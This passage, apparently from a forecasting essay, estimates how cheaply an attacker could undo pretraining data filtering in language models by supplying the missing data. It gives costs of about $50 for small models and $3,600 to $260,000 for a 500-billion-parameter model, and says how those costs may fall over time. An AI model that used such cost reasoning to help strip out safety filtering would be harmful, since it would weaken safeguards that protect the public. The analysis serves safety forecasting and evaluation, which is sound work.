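Filtering in small models has already been defeated for tens of dollars, and Maiwald and colleagues think there may be cheaper attacks than the one they tested. The 15% applies mainly to subjects where an attacker can't easily get the missing data. Evidence that agents can collect and prepare such data would lower the forecast, while effective controls on who can obtain it would raise the forecast.

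The forecast for large filtered models is the least certain, because nobody has published a suitable test. Suppose a model has 500 billion parameters, about 72 times as many as the one in *Deep Ignorance*. If undoing the filter takes the same amount of text at both sizes, the cost rises from $50 to about $3,600. If the text has to grow in proportion to the model, the cost is about $260,000. The limited evidence so far is closer to the first assumption, but Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models.

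Even a cost of $260,000 might not last. It would drop below $10,000 in about two years and three months at the forum essay's faster rate, or in almost ten years with improvements in hardware alone. A developer could settle much of the uncertainty by training a large model with and without the filtered material and letting outsiders measure the cost of making the second version as capable as the first. A result above $100,000 would justify raising the 12-month estimate to perhaps 75%, and one below $5,000 cutting it to about 15%.
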